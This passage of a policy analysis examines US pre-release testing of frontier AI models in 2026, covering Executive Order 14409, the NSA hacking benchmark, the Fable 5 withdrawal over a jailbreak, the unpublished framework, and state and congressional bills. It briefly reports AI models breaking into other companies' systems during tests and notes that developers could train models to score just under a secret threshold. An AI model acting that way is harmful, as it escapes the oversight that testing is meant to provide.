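Others would let developers decide whether to release a model but hold them accountable for the decision. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends laws that require companies to disclose how they manage risks and the government to check what they say. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules by acting too early or leave people unprotected by waiting. Disclosure gives them evidence for better rules later without delaying any release. But under these laws, a company can describe a dangerous model honestly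 and release it anyway.

Making developers liable for the harm their models cause would give them a financial reason to prevent it, and they know more about their models than any official does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) suggests that developers keep detailed records, which could help prevent harm and help courts settle claims faster. But a victim may never learn which model a criminal used, and a developer worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage.

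Independent examiners could find problems before they lead to lawsuits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing examiners inside AI companies, as the Pentagon places staff in weapons factories, so that they could watch decisions as they happened. They might see a rushed test or an ignored warning that test scores would not reveal. They would need a standard to check against and someone to report failures to. If whoever received those reports could stop a release, the audit would become a form of approval.

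## Who decides on release in the United States now

In the United States, the developer normally decides whether and when to release a model. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump invited developers to let the government examine the models most capable of hacking before release, but he gave no official the power to refuse a release. Ten days later, his administration used a different power to make Anthropic withdraw two models that customers were already using.

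### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order gave three departments 60 days to set up a system for testing models before release. The departments were the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security acting through CISA. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

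The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required the departments first to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking, and to set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The departments then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

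Suppose a developer asks in February whether a new model is covered and learns that it is. The developer gives the government access on March 1. On March 31, it shares the model with a power company, a bank and a maker of security software, which use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. The developer can then sell the model to the public whenever it chooses.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although some news reports described them as a period before public release. They are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the framework. An earlier draft reportedly called for 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

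The order therefore deals mainly with who gets a model first. Its other provisions fit this purpose. One directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Another creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed. A water company that repairs its billing system in April is safer if criminals can't use the model until May. But a fixed period may be too short. If a model finds 600 serious flaws and software companies can fix 10 a day, they will have fixed only half after 30 days.

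The threshold covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model that gave expert help with a dangerous virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers. The institute could still test such a model under its own agreements with developers.

### What is voluntary

By its own terms, this part of the order can't be used to create mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. A developer can refuse to take part and release its model the next day without penalty under the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that volunteers a model can't sue under it if officials take six weeks.

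Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that companies can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That is true once a model is public, because the NSA can pay for access or download the weights like anyone else, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model. Even if the NSA finds that a model is covered, the developer has no new legal duty.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. It also notes that storing sensitive details of many companies' models on government computers would create an attractive target for hackers.

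### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Developers considering whether to volunteer also know what happened to Anthropic. On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's new model. The administration quickly restricted the model's export. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user of Fable 5 and of the more advanced Mythos 5. The restrictions didn't directly require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but American export rules can also cover foreign citizens inside the country, and a company with millions of users can't easily check everyone's nationality.

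The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that this was the first known case in which the government had effectively told a leading AI company that its models weren't safe for the public. The report from Amazon's researchers prompted the Commerce Department, the institute's parent, to impose the restrictions. The PBS account mentions no test by the institute.

On the public evidence, officials used test results poorly in this decision. The British institute had found jailbreaks for every model it had tested, so a rule against models with jailbreaks would remove all of them from sale. To justify the decision, officials needed to show that this jailbreak let people do something dangerous that they couldn't do with other models. Anthropic said that other models, including some open-source ones, could do the same things, and Ramkumar reported that many security experts who had seen the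 findings agreed. Officials may have known something they didn't publish. They also had a reason to act quickly, since a month-long review is little use if criminals are already exploiting a flaw.

The cutoff was evidently temporary, because METR's volunteers used Fable 5 in a study METR published in November. The episode could still affect the voluntary framework for years. It may persuade some companies to cooperate with officials who can shut down their products, but it may also make them reluctant to show those officials a weakness. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply.

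### What part the institute has

In the order, Trump told the three departments to consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, as they designed the benchmark and the framework. He didn't mention the institute, and he didn't include NIST among the officials the NSA's director must consult when deciding what counts as a covered model.

Reuters reported in October that the institute "plays a role" in the framework but didn't specify the role. The institute has experienced testers and existing agreements with five developers, so it would be natural for the NSA to borrow its staff or use its unclassified tests. According to Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believe the order assigns a new group work the institute was already doing. A developer may now have to arrange two sets of government tests for one model, and nobody has said publicly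 whether the two groups share their results.

Authority over the institute has been moving toward the White House. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it, according to an account Reuters cited. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

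### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on August 3 that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking ability, but that the official gave no details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests.

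White House staff went over the framework with AI companies on August 4. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said the administration would give details only to participating companies.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and sued federal agencies to get them, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026), published on September 3. A week later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the administration still hadn't published the framework. The government then gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

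The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Cairncross's office sent the refusal in a letter. The full framework seems not to have been published by early December.

On September 29, the administration also announced an accord with AI companies. Vance used the occasion to praise working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but six weeks later the administration hadn't said how it would monitor them, according to the AP report on ABC News.

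### What the institute stopped publishing

On June 9, the Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. The officials were reportedly worried that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the public has never seen the instruction.

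Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 30 in response to the report. He asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

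AP wrote in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, but this is too broad. NIST's list of the institute's work shows these publications after the June instruction:

| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from China's Z.ai |
| July 23 | Assessment of Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, with the British institute |
| September 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.3, from Z.ai |
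| October | Practices for handling incidents in training and testing |
| November 24 | Draft guidance on measuring uplift |

All three models are Chinese, but the institute hadn't published much about American ones before June either. The latest report on NIST's list devoted to an American model dates from 2024, and later reports included American models only for comparison. The public record therefore looks much the same before and after the pause. The pause may have stopped reports the institute was planning, but outsiders can't check this.

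The Kimi K3 assessment shows one small sign of greater caution. The GLM-5.2 assessment named the American models and gave their scores, but in the text of the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI referred only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". That may have been a response to the June instruction, or the two institutes may simply have kept a preliminary report short.

The British institute still publishes detailed results on American models. It announced on December 1 that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range. An American hospital has to rely on these British reports if it wants a government's assessment of how well American models can hack.

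### Secret tests and secret rules

The order doesn't explain why the hacking benchmark should be classified, but there are good reasons. If the tasks became public, developers might train on them by accident or on purpose. Some tasks may use software flaws that the NSA knows about and foreign governments don't. A developer that knew the threshold could also train its model to score just below it. And announcing that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking would tell foreign spies which model to steal.

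These reasons apply to the tasks, the threshold and some of the results. They are much weaker for the framework, which the order doesn't require anyone to classify. Without helping anyone break into a computer, the administration could publish how a developer applies, how long each step takes, who can become a trusted partner and what a company can do if it disagrees with a result.

The government has published the rules for secret decisions before. In 2017, during Trump's first term, the White House released the rules agencies use to decide whether to tell a company about a flaw in its software or keep the flaw secret for spying. The NSA is deeply involved in those decisions. The flaws stayed secret, but outsiders could read which agencies took part and what they had to consider.

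Keeping the framework secret from the public also does little to stop participating companies from gaming it, since the government has briefed them on it. The secrecy mostly disadvantages everyone else, including smaller developers, who can't prepare for a test they haven't read about. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the government may be quietly giving some companies a head start. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration also left most open-source developers out of its preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants it to publish the framework.

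The Cato Institute (2026) complains that the public won't learn which companies are covered, what criteria the government uses or who gets early access. Early access could be worth a lot of money. Suppose two companies sell software to hospitals, and only one is a trusted partner. In April, that company uses the new model to find and fix security flaws in its product. When criminals get the model in May, the hospitals using its rival's software are still exposed. The first company can then sell its product as the safer one, and its rival can't find out why officials didn't choose it.

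Publishing the rules would let outsiders notice if the government failed to follow them, though it wouldn't show whether the tests are any good. The government could also publish yearly totals, such as how many models it tested, how many were covered and how many developers delayed a release. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even totals might reveal something about a particular company, so the government might have to wait some months before publishing them.

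### One agency as author and judge

The NSA may both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch its mistakes.

The order is less clear on this point than the objection suggests. It tells the departments to determine the threshold for covered models and adds that the NSA's director shall make "such a determination". Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Elsewhere the order leaves it to "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model is covered. The Federation reads the order as giving the director both decisions. Budd's letter offers a third reading, in which the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The unpublished framework may settle the question. Until it does, the Federation's reading is a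 reasonable guess, because the agency that runs a classified test is usually the one that can interpret it.

Mistakes would be likely for models near the threshold. Suppose a model is covered if it solves at least 50 of 100 secret tasks, and one model would solve 52 on average. That model would score below 50 by chance about 31% of the time. A second team could repeat the test, check for faulty tasks and ask why the threshold was 50.

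The Federation proposes that the Defense Department give this job to government-funded research centers run by universities or nonprofits, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and government contracts, and limits on their outside work mean they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud computing in roughly this way, with outside assessors examining a service and officials deciding whether to authorize it. The Federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners.

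The proposal would add a check while protecting the benchmark's secrets, which answers the main argument for leaving everything to the NSA. But the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, pays for much of these centers' work, so they would be independent of OpenAI but not fully independent of the agency they were checking. The government could reduce this problem by having the centers report to Congress's intelligence committees as well. A second round of testing would also take time, and the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

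The NSA also has its own interest in the models, because one that finds flaws in foreign networks is valuable to spies. On June 5, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff. An agency eager to use a model may be slower to see its dangers, although it will probably understand its abilities very well. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* questions whether an intelligence agency should be the main judge of powerful AI systems, and warns that secrecy will reduce public trust in the United States and abroad.

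### Buying AI

The government can refuse a product for its own use without a licensing law. According to NIST, the institute helps evaluate models for the USAi platform under a March 2026 agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA). If GSA rejects a model because of a bad result, federal employees can't use it on the platform, but the developer can still sell it to everyone else.

This power could influence developers more than the size of the contracts suggests, because a bank may hesitate to buy an agent that the government has turned down. It would work best if GSA published a minimum standard in advance, for example that hijacking attacks must succeed in fewer than 1% of tests. NIST's short description of the agreement doesn't include such a standard, and the agencies don't seem to have announced that any model failed.

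Officials can also use the government's purchasing power for reasons unrelated to tests. Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The dispute was about contract terms and led to several lawsuits. Buyers outside the government would learn more from a rejection if officials stated whether the model had failed a test or its developer had refused a condition.

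### State laws and bills in Congress

California has gone further than the federal government in making safety promises enforceable. Its law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

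SB 53 can make a test by the institute binding, though it doesn't require one. A large developer that breaks its own published plan can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's plan promises the institute access to every major model before release, skipping that step could break state law. A cautious company might leave the promise out of its plan for that reason. Each fine is also small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

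New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature had passed a version that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on a version that dropped the ban and was much closer to California's law, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state gives an official the job of approving models.

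In Congress, some bills would strengthen the institute and others would make testing compulsory:

| Measure | Testing before release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must follow their own published plans | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| House bill to put the institute into law | Stays voluntary | House Science Committee approved it on June 25, 2026; not enacted |
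| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and continuing risk assessments for the largest developers | Introduced on July 23, 2026; no committee vote by late August |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Compulsory evaluation of certain AI models | Introduced in 2025; still only a proposal in July 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory participation in an Energy Department testing program | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not enacted |

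The last of these proposals, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to approval regulation. A developer that released an advanced model without complying with it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If Congress passed the bill, the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would be in charge instead of the institute.

The Congressional Research Service also lists a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would set out security testing for frontier models. Sponsors circulate a discussion draft for comment before introducing a bill. Time is short for all of these proposals because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then has to start again.
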